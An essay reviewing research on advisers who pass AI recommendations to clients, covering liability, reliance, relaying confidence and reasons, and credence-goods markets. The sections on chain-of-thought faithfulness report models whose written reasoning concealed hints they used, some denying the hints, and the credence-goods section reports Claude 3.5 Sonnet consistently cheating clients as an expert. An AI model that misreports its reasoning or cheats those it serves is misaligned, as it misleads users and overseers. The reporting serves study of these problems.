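How much extra blame an adviser faces in practice depends partly on the courts. Legal scholars had warned that doctors who accept unorthodox advice from an AI system would increase their risk of liability, because malpractice law favours standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this prediction on potential jurors. They recruited a nationally representative sample of US adults and analysed 1,356 responses after excluding about a third of participants, nearly all for failing comprehension checks.

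Each participant read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor either accepted or rejected the recommendation, and in every version the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. Sorting the average ratings by the treatment the patient received brings out the pattern:

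| Treatment given | Following the AI system | Against the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | 5.77 | 4.55 |
| Nonstandard dose | 5.09 | 3.87 |

Jurors rated the doctor 1.22 points higher when she followed the system, whichever dose she gave, and 0.68 points higher when she gave the standard dose, whether or not the system had recommended it. Following the system therefore counted nearly twice as much as giving the standard dose. A doctor who receives a nonstandard recommendation cannot protect herself by giving the standard dose instead, because jurors rated that slightly worse than accepting the advice.

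This looks much like the extra blame in McLaughlin and Spiess's model. But the ratings measure how reasonable a decision seemed to people reading a short story, and points on a seven-point scale can't be converted into verdicts or damages. Real jurors would hear experts from both sides, and many malpractice claims settle before trial. Tobia and colleagues also point out that a doctor's legal risk depends on the chance of harm as well as the chance of blame after harm. If she is confident that the system is wrong, rejecting its advice may still be safer, because the patient is less likely to come to harm. A later randomised trial in more than one country, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, applied the same framework, and its title indicates that following AI advice can reduce liability.

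Radiology offers a simpler test, because the AI and the radiologist look at the same scan. Bernstein and colleagues asked participants to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. Medicine@Brown (2025) reports that participants sided with the patient notably more often if the AI had found the bleed than if it had missed it too. When the AI had also missed it, they sided with the patient half the time, but only one-third of the time if the researchers told them how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong. The radiologist had made the same mistake in each case, so the differences came from what participants knew about the AI.

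Agreeing with the machine was only a partial defence for the doctor, since half the participants still sided with the patient when both had missed the bleed. Agreeing with a model probably won't fully protect other advisers either.

A follow-up in March 2026 looked at the radiologist's procedure. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes a case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI flagged. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which worsened the bleeding and caused permanent injury. Mock jurors sided with the patient less often if the radiologist had read the scan twice with AI assistance than if she had read it once. Since the error and the injury were the same, the jurors seem to have given her credit for the more careful process. Penn State, whose radiologist Michael Bruno worked on the study, also attributes the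 difference to how the AI fitted into the radiologist's workflow.

These studies measured how outsiders judge a professional after something has gone wrong, not how far doctors rely on AI or how patients fare. *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021), a commentary on this kind of research, argues that liability is likely to influence whether doctors follow AI advice. In interviews about psychiatry for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, physicians were wary of the legal risk of departing from a system's recommendation. One said that if a psychiatrist trusted the machine and the patient died by suicide, it would still be the psychiatrist's fault.

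*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, explains that a clinician may be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for ignoring a correct one. The review cites a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol, who reports that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. Sokol advises clinicians to record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, and to have a reason beyond the fact that the system produced it. This form of process accountability does not automatically favour the model.

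### Reliance when someone will review the figure

Jurors' attitudes give advisers a motive to rely on a model. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023) tested whether people actually rely on one more when they expect scrutiny, using 410 participants recruited online.

Aghazadeh and colleagues asked participants to estimate the value of a house they imagined owning. Some needed the figure to decide whether to sell, while others had to report it on a small-business loan application that a lender would look at. Each made a first estimate from photographs, details of the house and the prices of similar homes. They then received a valuation from either an online algorithm or an estate agent, always 6 per cent lower than their own, and gave a final figure. Half the participants also learned that 90 per cent of the source's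 valuations came within $5,000 of the sale price. The researchers measured the weight on advice, which is how far participants moved from their first estimate towards the valuation they received.

For participants who received the algorithm's valuation, the average weights were:

| Information about accuracy | Deciding whether to sell | Reporting to a lender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.72 |
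| "90 per cent accurate" | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Without an accuracy figure, people who had to report to a lender moved much further towards the algorithm. Aghazadeh and colleagues had not predicted this, and they suggest that people who have to defend a number want a source that looks objective. They tested this idea with another 101 people, who all had to report to a lender and could choose their source. Of these, 54 per cent chose the algorithm when the instructions asked for an objective estimate, compared with 37 per cent when the instructions asked for an accurate one. The difference was at the edge of statistical significance, but it fits the participants' view that people are more prone to bias and algorithms more prone to error.

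An adviser with the same beliefs might rely on a model because its figure is easier to defend, even if she thought a colleague's judgement was more likely to be right. The client would prefer the colleague's judgement.

Learning about the algorithm's accuracy led people deciding whether to sell to give its advice more weight, but not people reporting to a lender. In the lender condition, the same information about the estate agent raised the weight given to the agent's advice from 0.58 to 0.79. Aghazadeh and colleagues had predicted that closer scrutiny would draw attention to the algorithm's 10 per cent error rate, and that people forgive such errors more readily in a human. They also mention that reliance on the algorithm in the lender condition may already have been so high that it had little room to rise.

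The experiment shows how much people relied on the advice, but the house had no known correct price, so we can't tell whether a weight of 0.72 was wiser than one of 0.53. The participants were members of the public acting for themselves, and they answered to a lender who might turn them down. A client who depends on the advice could create a different kind of pressure. The two conditions also differed little in how accountable people felt, with averages of 3.82 and 3.44 on a seven-point scale of concern about justifying their use of the advice. Deciding to sell a house and filling in a loan form differ in other ways too, some of which may explain part of the result.

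### Swiss caseworkers who could ignore the model

A field trial in Swiss employment offices came much closer to the full chain of model, adviser and client, and its result was nearly the opposite. *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) describes how the Swiss government tried to help caseworkers choose among training courses, work programmes and other measures for the unemployed. Earlier research had found that caseworkers matched people to programmes no better than random allocation.

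In 2005 the researchers randomly gave 146 caseworkers access to a statistical system and left 137 others without it. For each jobseeker, the system predicted how many months of stable employment they would have in the next year after each type of programme, or with no programme for now. It also showed which options were clearly better than the rest, given the uncertainty in the estimates. Caseworkers saw the predictions on a simple website, which was updated every two weeks with new information. They had a one-hour introduction and were free to follow or ignore the advice.

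Most of them did nothing with it. Caseworkers opened the predictions for only 37 per cent of their clients. Within 90 days, the programme they chose matched the system's top recommendation for 12 per cent of jobseekers. The researchers had also computed predictions for the clients of the other caseworkers, without showing them to anyone, and there the match was 12 per cent as well. Counting any of the options that the system rated among the best raised the figure to 29 per cent, again in both groups. (In Geneva, caseworkers hardly ever looked at the predictions, so the researchers left its offices out of most of the analysis.)

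The 12 per cent match rate is about what picking at random from the seven to nine options would produce. Without the comparison group, someone might have taken it as a sign that caseworkers occasionally followed the system. If they had followed the top recommendation in just a quarter of the cases they opened, the match rate would have risen to around 20 per cent.

Behncke and colleagues suggest that the caseworkers either ignored the system or were overconfident, believing their own experience was better than anything statistics could add. Pride and fear for their jobs may also have contributed. Canada had built a similar system in the 1990s, and frontline staff resisted it as a threat to their jobs. The government deleted the system's database in 2002, before anyone had used it in the field. Behncke and colleagues also warn that caseworkers who have to obey such a system may come to see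 themselves as subordinates of a computer.

The caseworkers may also have had a good reason to ignore the system. It predicted stable employment within a year, but many of them had other goals. In a survey about clients with few qualifications, around 40 per cent of Swiss caseworkers named improving the client's personal situation as their main goal, and 35 per cent named a lasting return to work. Only 25 per cent named a rapid return to work, which is what Swiss law emphasises. A caseworker who sends an anxious client on a course to steady him may be pursuing an outcome the model was not built to predict, rather than misjudging the model's accuracy.

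Caseworkers also could not easily learn whether the system was better than they were. They usually lose track of clients who leave the register, and a client who becomes unemployed again may go to a colleague or another office. Caseworkers therefore rarely find out how their own choices worked out, let alone what would have happened if they had followed the model, which makes it hard to hold them accountable for outcomes.

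The trial recorded which programmes caseworkers chose and was designed to track jobseekers' employment a year later. But access to the predictions did not change those choices, so comparing the two groups cannot show whether following the system would have helped anyone find work. The trial is also weak evidence of how far clients rely on advisers, because jobseekers who refused an assigned programme lost benefits.

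Behncke and colleagues conclude that giving caseworkers complete discretion is unlikely to work, and that future trials should reward them for complying. Rewards might stop caseworkers from ignoring the recommendations, but would also leave them personally worse off when they depart from one, a problem McLaughlin and Spiess warn about. A caseworker who knows that a client has a drinking problem the database does not record would then have a reason to send him on the recommended course anyway. Rewarding caseworkers for their clients' later employment would avoid this, but the employment office would have to track people long after they had stopped being its clients.

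## Explaining a recommendation the adviser did not make

After deciding how far to follow a model, an adviser still has to give the client a recommendation, and the client may well ask for the reasons behind it. *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) reports interviews with 16 US workers who use AI systems in their jobs. Five worked in banks where an automated system approves or refuses loans and staff pass on the result. One banker said, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." A loan officer described two friends in very similar circumstances who had both applied. The system approved one and refused the other, and he could only say he didn't know why and apologise.

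Lee and colleagues call such a worker an "explainer-of-record", the person who has to answer to customers for a decision the system made. The staff wanted reasons they could pass on, such as why a customer was refused and what the customer could change to get a different answer. Two branch managers also mentioned applicants who had gone bankrupt after a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance. They thought the system had missed this context, but they had few ways to add it. The researchers did not interview customers, so the study covers only the workers' side of these conversations.

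### The four parts of a relayed recommendation

An adviser can pass on the recommendation itself, the model's confidence in it, the reasons for it, and its limits, meaning the conditions in which it is likely to be wrong. She can drop or alter any of these, or invent something the model never produced. Suppose a bank's model gives the following output about a loan to a freelance photographer:

- **Recommendation:** invest
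- **Confidence:** a 70 per cent chance of repayment
- **Reasons:** the instalments are small compared with her income
- **Limits:** the training data included few self-employed borrowers, so the estimate is less reliable than usual

The banker might tell her customer, "I'd go ahead with this one." He gets the recommendation and nothing else.

The banker might instead say, "This one is safe. She earns well, and people who borrow to buy equipment look after their business." This turns the 70 per cent chance into near-certainty, reduces a comparison between instalments and income to a claim about income alone, and leaves out the limits. The banker has also invented the remark about equipment. It sounds sensible, and she may believe it, but it was not part of the model's output.

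A third version would be, "Our system estimates the chance of repayment at about seven in ten, mainly because the instalments are small for her income. Its data includes few self-employed borrowers, so I'd trust that figure less than usual."

All three versions recommend the loan, but they could lead to different decisions, because only the third gives the customer a reason to hesitate. As in the earlier examples, suppose a repaid loan earns him one unit and a default costs him two. He gains a tenth of a unit on average if the chance of repayment is 70 per cent, but loses a fifth of a unit if the true chance for self-employed borrowers is 60 per cent.

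Some models do not supply all four parts. Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 Belgian physicians for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, and one complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know." A radiologist in the study by Lee and colleagues wanted a warning whenever a scan differed from the system's training data, for instance in slice thickness. Without such a warning, the adviser has to work out the system's limits herself, and a client who isn't told about them may assume there are none.

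### What people leave out when they pass on a forecast

Advisers may unintentionally leave out how confident the model was. In *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025) ran online experiments with more than 5,000 people. Some participants listened to short forecasts about house prices in a US city and the revenue of a US retailer, then recorded voice messages passing them on. Each forecast predicted either an increase or a decrease, and sounded either reliable or unreliable. In some recordings, for example, the speaker said "definitely" or "possibly", and claimed to be highly confident or not at all confident. To encourage faithful retelling, the researchers paid participants according to how closely their messages' effect on listeners' beliefs matched that of the originals.

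Other participants heard either an original forecast or a retelling, and the researchers compared how much each group's beliefs depended on what the original speaker had said. Retelling lost 34 per cent of the information about the direction of the forecast and 91 per cent of the information about its reliability. Only about a third of the retellings mentioned reliability. Even the longest tenth, which were about as long as the originals, mentioned it less than 30 per cent of the time.

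The retellings made unreliable forecasts sound more reliable than they were, and reliable ones less reliable. If an adviser passed on recommendations this way, the client could no longer tell the firm ones from the hesitant ones. The client in the earlier worked example relied on that difference to do better than by following every recommendation.

When asked, the participants rated reliability as important as the forecast itself, and most expected it to be easier to communicate. They also remembered it accurately when the researchers asked about it afterwards, but it didn't come to mind while they were speaking. When the researchers put a reminder on the recording screen to communicate both the forecast and its reliability, the gap between the two kinds of loss disappeared.

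That suggests an easy remedy for advisers, such as a prompt beside the model's output or a line in the client's letter for stating confidence. The client could also ask how reliable the recommendation is, but Graeber and colleagues found that people asking for information almost never did this in a large collection of everyday British conversations. Speakers were, however, more likely to mention reliability when something in the question prompted them to.

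These experiments involved no AI and no professional advisers. A banker who can see the model's figure might remember to mention it more often than someone speaking from memory, but she may also have reasons to leave it out that the participants didn't have.

An adviser who has an AI system write to the client for her could lose the caveats as well. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) tested what happened when AI systems repeatedly passed a text to one another. Two-thirds of the tracked pieces of information disappeared within the first 20 rounds. Places, organisations and key people tended to survive, while hedges, quotations and qualifiers disappeared quickly. A single redraft should lose much less than 20 rounds would, but the adviser would still need to check that her "probably" is still in the letter before she sends it.

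### Why an adviser may sound surer than the model

A banker may fear that customers will go elsewhere if she sounds doubtful. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, found some support for this fear. In three experiments, students compared two fictional financial advisers who judged how likely various stocks were to rise. The students tended to prefer an overconfident adviser to one who was reasonably well calibrated.

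Price and Stone explain this with a "confidence heuristic", the rule of thumb that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. Suppose two advisers pick the same ten stocks to rise, and seven do. One adviser gave each stock a 70 per cent chance of rising, and the other gave each 95 per cent. The first described the odds accurately, but someone using the heuristic would take the second to be the better judge.

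Later research suggests that honesty about uncertainty is less damaging to advisers. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants. People thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but they did not mark advisers down for giving a probability or a range, or for saying that one outcome was more likely than another. When choosing between two advisers, they were more likely to choose the one whose advice was uncertain.

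On this evidence, saying "I'm not sure about this loan" could lower the customer's respect for the banker, while saying "about seven in ten loans like this are repaid" should not. An adviser with a model may find the second easier to say, because she has a number to quote. The wording does not fully explain why the studies disagree, though, since the well-calibrated adviser in Price and Stone's experiments also spoke in terms of likelihood, and participants still preferred the overconfident one.

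The answer may depend partly on who is listening. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* finds that people who think reflectively rate moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. It also finds that advisers who make several predictions can seem more expert by lowering their average confidence, if they vary it more from one prediction to the next. An adviser who is firm about some recommendations and hesitant about others could then seem more expert as well as being more useful. None of these studies tested an adviser passing on a model's confidence rather than her own.

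### Plausible reasons and the model's actual reasons

Clients want reasons as well as confidence. Many current AI systems will write out reasons on request, often as a chain of thought, a step-by-step account leading to the answer. An adviser can easily repeat these steps to her client, but the steps may not have produced the recommendation.

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), following Jacovi and Goldberg, calls an explanation plausible if people find it satisfying, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. A faithful explanation can still describe bad reasoning. If a model turned down a loan because of the applicant's postcode, a faithful explanation would mention the postcode, while a plausible one might cite her savings.

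*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers added text to a question to suggest a particular answer. The models' answers shifted towards the suggestion, but their written reasoning never mentioned it. In later work on models trained to reason at length, some stated that they could see no hints in the question while demonstrably using them.

An adviser could easily influence a model's recommendation without realizing it. Suppose a lawyer asks a model whether her client should settle and mentions that she is inclined to think so. The model recommends settling and gives three good legal arguments. If it would not have recommended settling without her remark, the client will hear the arguments as support for her opinion, even though the model gave them partly because of it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns that plausible reasoning in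 legal work can also hide biases that a model learned from its training data.

Careful reading may not reveal the problem. *State over Tokens* (2025) reports that people fail to identify which parts of a model's written reasoning caused which others, and warns that reasoning that looks rational can increase trust without justifying it. More encouragingly, *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an earlier study in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary models, though that study used only one type of hint and one multiple-choice test.

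An unfaithful reason can still be a good one. If the photographer's instalments are small for her income, that supports lending to her whether or not the model took it into account. But the banker can honestly give this as her own reason only after she has checked the fact and judged its importance herself. She misleads her customer if she says the model recommended the loan for that reason when she doesn't know that it did.

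An adviser's account of her own reasons can be unfaithful too. If she follows the model because she fears blame for overriding it, she may still tell the client that her reason was the borrower's income. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* (Stroud, Minteer and colleagues, 2025), 31 of 42 US patients thought it important for their provider to explain how an AI result had led to a decision about their care. That explanation concerns the provider's own reasoning, so she can give it even if nobody can explain the model's. An adviser might say, for instance, that the system is usually right about cases like this one and that she found nothing in the file to contradict its recommendation.

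### Health workers and the jaundice app

Passing on a model's reasons is harder still if the adviser misunderstands them. Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *If it is easy to understand, then it will have value*, studied 35 community health workers in rural Uttar Pradesh, India. The workers, all women, visit families at home to give advice and basic care. They had a few weeks of medical training and an average of 14 years in the job.

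Each woman used a tablet to photograph a doll the researchers had coloured yellow, and an app showed a diagnosis of jaundice and its severity. The app had no working model and showed results the researchers had chosen in advance. It also showed simplified versions of two common kinds of AI explanation, which mark the parts of an image that contributed most to the result.

The women had trouble with every part of the output except the diagnosis. Many treated the result as certain, as they would a thermometer reading, and one said that "a machine can never be wrong." When an explanation contradicted what they knew, they doubted themselves rather than the app. One woman mistook the app's confidence percentage, "95", for a body temperature, and was then puzzled by the 3 and the 2 next to the other possible diagnoses.

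They also mistook the reasons for symptoms. All of them knew that jaundice affects the whole body, but when they looked at the highlighted pictures, they said that some parts had more of it than others. One said that there was less jaundice in the foot. But yellow feet are a sign of severe jaundice, so the foot's normal colour was evidence that the case was only moderate. A health worker who gave a mother this explanation would be telling her something false about her baby instead of the reason for the diagnosis.

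The choice of words also mattered. The closest Hindi word to "prediction" also means "prophecy". One woman concluded from this word that the app's diagnosis was uncertain and that a doctor would give the real one, so she understood the app's limits better than most of the others did. Replacing the colours with shapes or labelled outlines helped a few women, but most still read the marked areas as symptoms.

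The workers nevertheless wanted explanations, partly because they expected parents to trust them more and take a diagnosis more seriously if shown how the app had reached it. Some planned to be selective about what they explained, and one warned that explaining too much would make villagers panic. Okolo and colleagues found that explanations increased the workers' trust in the app even though the workers did not understand them. An explanation that an adviser misreads could therefore persuade both her and the client.

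No patients took part, so the study shows what the women understood but not what they would have told a family. According to *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026), an earlier study by Okolo and colleagues also found that Indian health workers knew little about AI and often treated its output as infallible.

Specialists can get more from the same kind of explanation. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) followed clinicians who assess infants' risk of cerebral palsy from videos of their movements. One clinician was troubled when she saw only the model's total risk score of 1 per cent, even though it matched the clinicians' own conclusion, and she asked to see what the score was based on. The developers then showed the risk for each five-second stretch of video. For another infant, the overall risk was 8 per cent but higher near the end of the video, so she and a colleague went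 straight to the last 30 seconds. She could compare the model's scores with her own observations because she knew what the movements meant.

### Whether an adviser may vouch for advice she cannot explain

The cerebral palsy clinicians could find reasons of their own in the video. Often an adviser can't, because the model combines hundreds of factors or gives only a score. Philosophers disagree about whether she may then put her name to its recommendation. The case against her doing so has four steps:

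1. An adviser who recommends something vouches for it, giving the client her word that it is sound.
2. She may vouch for a claim only if she has good grounds to believe it.
3. She has good grounds only if she can state the reasons that support it.
4. She cannot state the reasons behind an opaque model's recommendation.

If all four are true, she may not vouch for the recommendation.

John Hardwig's 1985 paper on relying on experts, *Epistemic Dependence*, argues against the demand that people be able to state the reasons for their beliefs. Hardwig says a person can have good reasons to believe something by having good reasons to think that someone else does. One of his examples is a physics article with 99 authors, none of whom could have produced or checked all the evidence alone. Doctors depend on others in this way whenever they use a laboratory result. By this standard, a banker does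 not need to know how a loan default model works to have good reasons to believe its predictions.

The obvious reply is that each piece of the physicists' evidence was known to at least one of them, so any of the 99 could have asked a colleague to explain a measurement. But if a model is opaque even to its developers, there may be no one who knows the reasons for its recommendation and could explain them.

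In their 2021 paper *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argue that a belief can be justified because a reliable process produced it, even if nobody can follow the process. Evidence of reliability can come from tests, the system's record in use and expert scrutiny. The banker can therefore give her network's test results as grounds for relying on its ratings.

But those results are averages, and the network may do worse with self-employed borrowers like the photographer. Someone who accepts Durán and Jongsma's view can reply that the adviser should use the network's record with similar borrowers, and should be less confident if there isn't one. Durán and Jongsma also accept that a doctor can be justified in believing a model's output without being justified in acting on it, since treatment raises ethical questions that accuracy does not settle.

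Jennifer Lackey argues that people may sometimes assert what they don't believe. She describes a teacher who rejects evolution for religious reasons but knows that the scientific evidence supports it, and who teaches it accurately to her pupils. In Lackey's view, the teacher does nothing wrong, and her pupils can learn from her. Similarly, an adviser who privately disagrees with a model's recommendation may be right to pass it on if the model's record is better than hers, although she shouldn't pretend to be convinced.

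Another of Lackey's examples supports the opposite conclusion. An oncologist tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer solely because a competent colleague, who reviewed his tests, told her the diagnosis and nothing else. The diagnosis is correct and her source is reliable, so she knows it is true. Lackey still thinks she should not assert it on that basis, because a patient is entitled to expect more than second-hand knowledge from his specialist. She cannot tell him what the scan showed or how sure she is, and he will want to know both.

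An adviser who repeats a model's output as her own conclusion is in much the same position. One solution is to attribute the conclusion to its source. The oncologist can claim no more than she knows by saying, "My colleague has reviewed your scans and believes this is cancer; I'll go through them with her today." The banker can likewise say, "The system rates this loan as low risk, and I can't tell you why." The client still knows less than he would like, but he knows what his adviser is and isn't vouching for.

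In *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making* (2021), Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch argue that patients need to know the reasons for a recommendation in order to take part in decisions about their treatment, and that a doctor who relies on an opaque model cannot give them those reasons. They also expect that doctors will be obliged to use such models once the models outperform them. The doctor's duty to use the best available source would then conflict with her duty to inform the patient.

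Doctors already prescribe some treatments they cannot fully explain. Psychiatrists prescribed lithium for decades without knowing how it worked, but they could still tell patients its likely benefits, its side effects and the alternatives. A patient can weigh those things against his own priorities without understanding the mechanism. If a doctor can give the same information about a treatment that a model recommends, the patient has most of what he needs to decide.

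That reply works less well when the recommendation already contains a choice about what matters. The system in the Swiss employment offices ranked programmes by the months of stable employment they were likely to bring. A jobseeker who cared more about his health, or about finding work he liked, could not tell from "this course is best for you" that the system had left those things out. His caseworker could tell him so without understanding the statistics, as long as she knew what the system was predicting.

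The bank staff whom Lee and colleagues interviewed often lacked even that kind of information. One branch manager said the system left staff not knowing what was going on. Durán and Jongsma's argument supports such an adviser only if someone shows her evidence that the system is reliable. Without that evidence, she can report the bank's decision and help the customer with what to do next, but she has no grounds for telling him the decision was sound.

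## What a client can check, and whether checking helps

A bank customer who hears "I'd go ahead with this one" can take the banker's word or try to check whether she is right. Checkability is how far he can find out whether the recommendation or the reasoning behind it is sound, given the time, effort and money he is willing to spend. Experiments give little support to the common assumption that anyone who can see how a model works can judge its advice. People judge advice better when they have evidence about the answer itself, but clients often can't get that evidence.

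### Five ways to check a recommendation

A client may be able to check a recommendation in one way but not in another. The table compares a loan a bank customer might fund, a diagnosis a doctor makes with an AI system, and a court case a lawyer cites after asking a chatbot.

| What the client might do | Loan | Diagnosis | Legal citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the inputs | Yes, if the banker shows him the application | Partly: he knows his symptoms but can't read the scan | Yes, if he supplied the facts of the dispute |
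| Follow the model's logic | Only if the model is simple | Rarely | He can read the argument, but it may not be how the model found the case |
| Test the recommendation against evidence | No, because repayment is in the future | Sometimes, with a further test | Yes, by looking up the case |
| See the outcome | Yes, but perhaps only after years | Often, but many illnesses clear up on their own | Yes, but the judge's decision depends on much else |
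| Get a second opinion | Yes | Yes | Yes, if he can afford another lawyer |

The loan customer can read everything the bank's network used, but he can't look up whether the borrower will repay. The lawyer's client can search a public database and see within minutes whether a case the chatbot cited exists, even if he has no idea how the chatbot found it. He would probably need a lawyer to tell him whether the case supports his argument or whether a higher court has since overruled it.

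An easy check helps only if someone makes it. In 2023 Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, used Google's chatbot Bard to find cases that might help end his court supervision early. He sent them to his own lawyer, who cited three of them in a court filing. Neither man had looked them up, and none of the three existed. In this case the client had used the model, but the same mistake can happen when an adviser uses one and passes the results to a client.

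A customer whose single loan turns out well learns very little from that outcome about whether his banker's advice was good. In the earlier worked example, a firm recommendation was right 90 per cent of the time and a hesitant one 63 per cent, so a good result is only 1.4 times as likely after a firm recommendation as after a hesitant one.

### Checking the adviser's account

The client may also want to know whether the adviser has passed on the recommendation accurately. When the banker in the earlier example called the photographer's loan "safe", a customer who could see her screen would have noticed that the model gave only a 70 per cent chance of repayment, but he wouldn't have known whether that figure was right. A customer who had only read an independent test of the model would know how often its ratings were right, but not whether the banker had repeated this one correctly.

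Before current AI systems existed, Nussbaumer, Matter and Schwabe (2012), in *"Enforced" vs. "Casual" Transparency*, replaced pen and paper in financial advice meetings with a tabletop display that the adviser and client used together. Their first design, which forced transparency on the meeting, failed. Their second made information available more casually. In experiments, clients found meetings with the second design more transparent than traditional ones, felt more in control and were more satisfied.

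These results describe how clients felt about the meeting and don't show that anyone made better decisions. The experiments also didn't test whether clients could check an AI recommendation. A shared screen would probably help them do that, because it would show the confidence figure and the warnings that people tend to leave out when they retell a forecast. But clients could misread these, as the health workers with the jaundice app did, so the adviser would still need to explain them.

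### Advice as a credence good

Economists call something a credence good if the buyer cannot judge its quality even after using it. A driver whose car runs again after an expensive repair knows that the mechanic solved the problem, but not whether a cheaper repair would have worked. Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer analysed such markets in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006), and later experiments build on their model.

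An expert who both diagnoses a problem and sells the remedy can cheat in three ways. She can provide too little, provide more than the client needs, or provide a cheap remedy and charge for an expensive one. Two rules limit this:

- **Verifiability** means that the client can see which remedy he received, so the expert can't charge him for a different one.
- **Liability** means that the expert has to solve the problem, so she can't provide too little.

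In this theory, "verifiability" means only that customers can tell which service they received. A driver can see that he has a new gearbox, for example, but he can't tell whether he needed one.

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, uses a market that shows what each rule should achieve. A client is equally likely to have a big problem or a small one, and receives 10 units if an expert solves it. An expensive remedy costs the expert 6 units and solves either problem, while a cheap one costs her 2 and solves only the small problem. Four experts compete on price, and a client who stays away receives 1.6. If everyone cares only about their own earnings, the theory predicts:

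| Rule | Price | What the expert does | Client's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 | Always provides the cheap remedy | 2 |
| Verifiability | 3 for the cheap remedy, 7 for the expensive one | Provides the right remedy | 5 |
| Liability | 5 for either remedy | Solves the problem, but charges the same even if it is small | 5 |

Verifiability works here because, at prices of 3 and 7, the expert earns one unit whichever remedy she provides, so she has no reason to choose the wrong one. If she earned more on one remedy, clients would expect her to push it and would go elsewhere. But this works only if clients know her costs and draw the right conclusion from her margins. When Erlei ran the market with people in both roles, liability made it more efficient but verifiability did not. Even with neither rule, the market did better than the theory predicts, partly because experts were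 more honest and clients more trusting than purely self-interested people would be.

An adviser with a model can cheat in similar ways. She might pass on its rating without reading the file and charge for a full review. With a record of her work, the client could detect the false charge but still wouldn't know whether her advice was good. Liability is harder to apply to advice than to car repairs, because good advice sometimes turns out badly. A banker who had to pay for every default would advise against many loans worth making, like the adviser in the earlier calculations who feared blame.

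Erlei also put Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that may behave differently from current ones, into the market. When AI systems played both roles and neither rule applied, no client approached an expert. The AI experts set prices too high and consistently chose to cheat, and the AI clients expected them to. When experts were not liable, human clients were also less willing to approach AI experts than human experts.

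In another version, human experts could hand over their decisions to the AI system, and most did. Some experts could also choose the system's goal, and the two most popular choices were to maximise the expert's own earnings and to maximise the combined earnings of expert and client. When clients could see the goal, experts who had chosen combined earnings attracted far more clients, and the market became more efficient than one with only human experts. The improvement disappeared when clients couldn't see the goal.

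This experiment had three parties, although the AI system acted for the expert instead of advising her. The clients benefited from knowing the system's goal, which is part of what Lee and See call its purpose, and needed no technical knowledge to use that information. An adviser could likewise tell a client whether a model ranks investments by expected return or by the bank's commission. But the experiment guaranteed that the stated goal was the real one. Erlei suggests that some regulation may be necessary before clients can rely on such statements outside the laboratory.

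Clients might also try to judge an expert by whether she uses AI. *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets* (2024) reports an online experiment in which high-ability experts were less likely than low-ability ones to invest in an algorithmic decision aid. The paper argues that an aid can make good and bad experts look alike to clients, so the good ones may go without it to stand out. The aid also had no effect on experts' honesty. A client who takes AI use as a sign of quality could therefore end up with a weaker expert who is no more honest.

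### Learning how good an algorithm is

People might learn to judge an algorithm by using it. Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022), in *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good*, tested this with 1,263 people recruited online. Participants had a minute to estimate the number of dots in a picture, where the true number was between 942 and 3,084. They then saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise their own. The algorithm counted the dots in three small areas near the edges and scaled up the result. But the dots were denser in the middle, so its estimates were consistently too low.

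After 16 pictures, participants who had received no help still could not judge the algorithm's quality. The researchers showed some participants how the algorithm worked, with squares marking the areas it had counted. They told others the right answer after each picture, and gave some both kinds of help. Each kind of help made people follow the algorithm less, but only learning the right answers made them more accurate. Participants who got both kinds were about as accurate as those who got neither.

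In 2022 the researchers reported that the explanation had markedly reduced accuracy. In *Advised by an Algorithm*, Biermann, Horton and Walter (2025) now conclude only that the explanation did not help, because the harm shrinks considerably when they leave out implausibly low guesses. They also put less emphasis on the idea that algorithmic advice is a credence good, since whether people can judge an algorithm depends heavily on the task.

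The explanation seems to have helped people notice the fault without helping them correct it. In the group that saw the explanation, the biased algorithm was still more accurate than the participants' own guesses in 13 of the 16 rounds, so ignoring it was often a mistake. They could have treated its estimate as a minimum, but the researchers found no sign that they did. Similarly, a client who hears that a model was trained on few self-employed borrowers may have reason to doubt its estimate but no better estimate to use instead.

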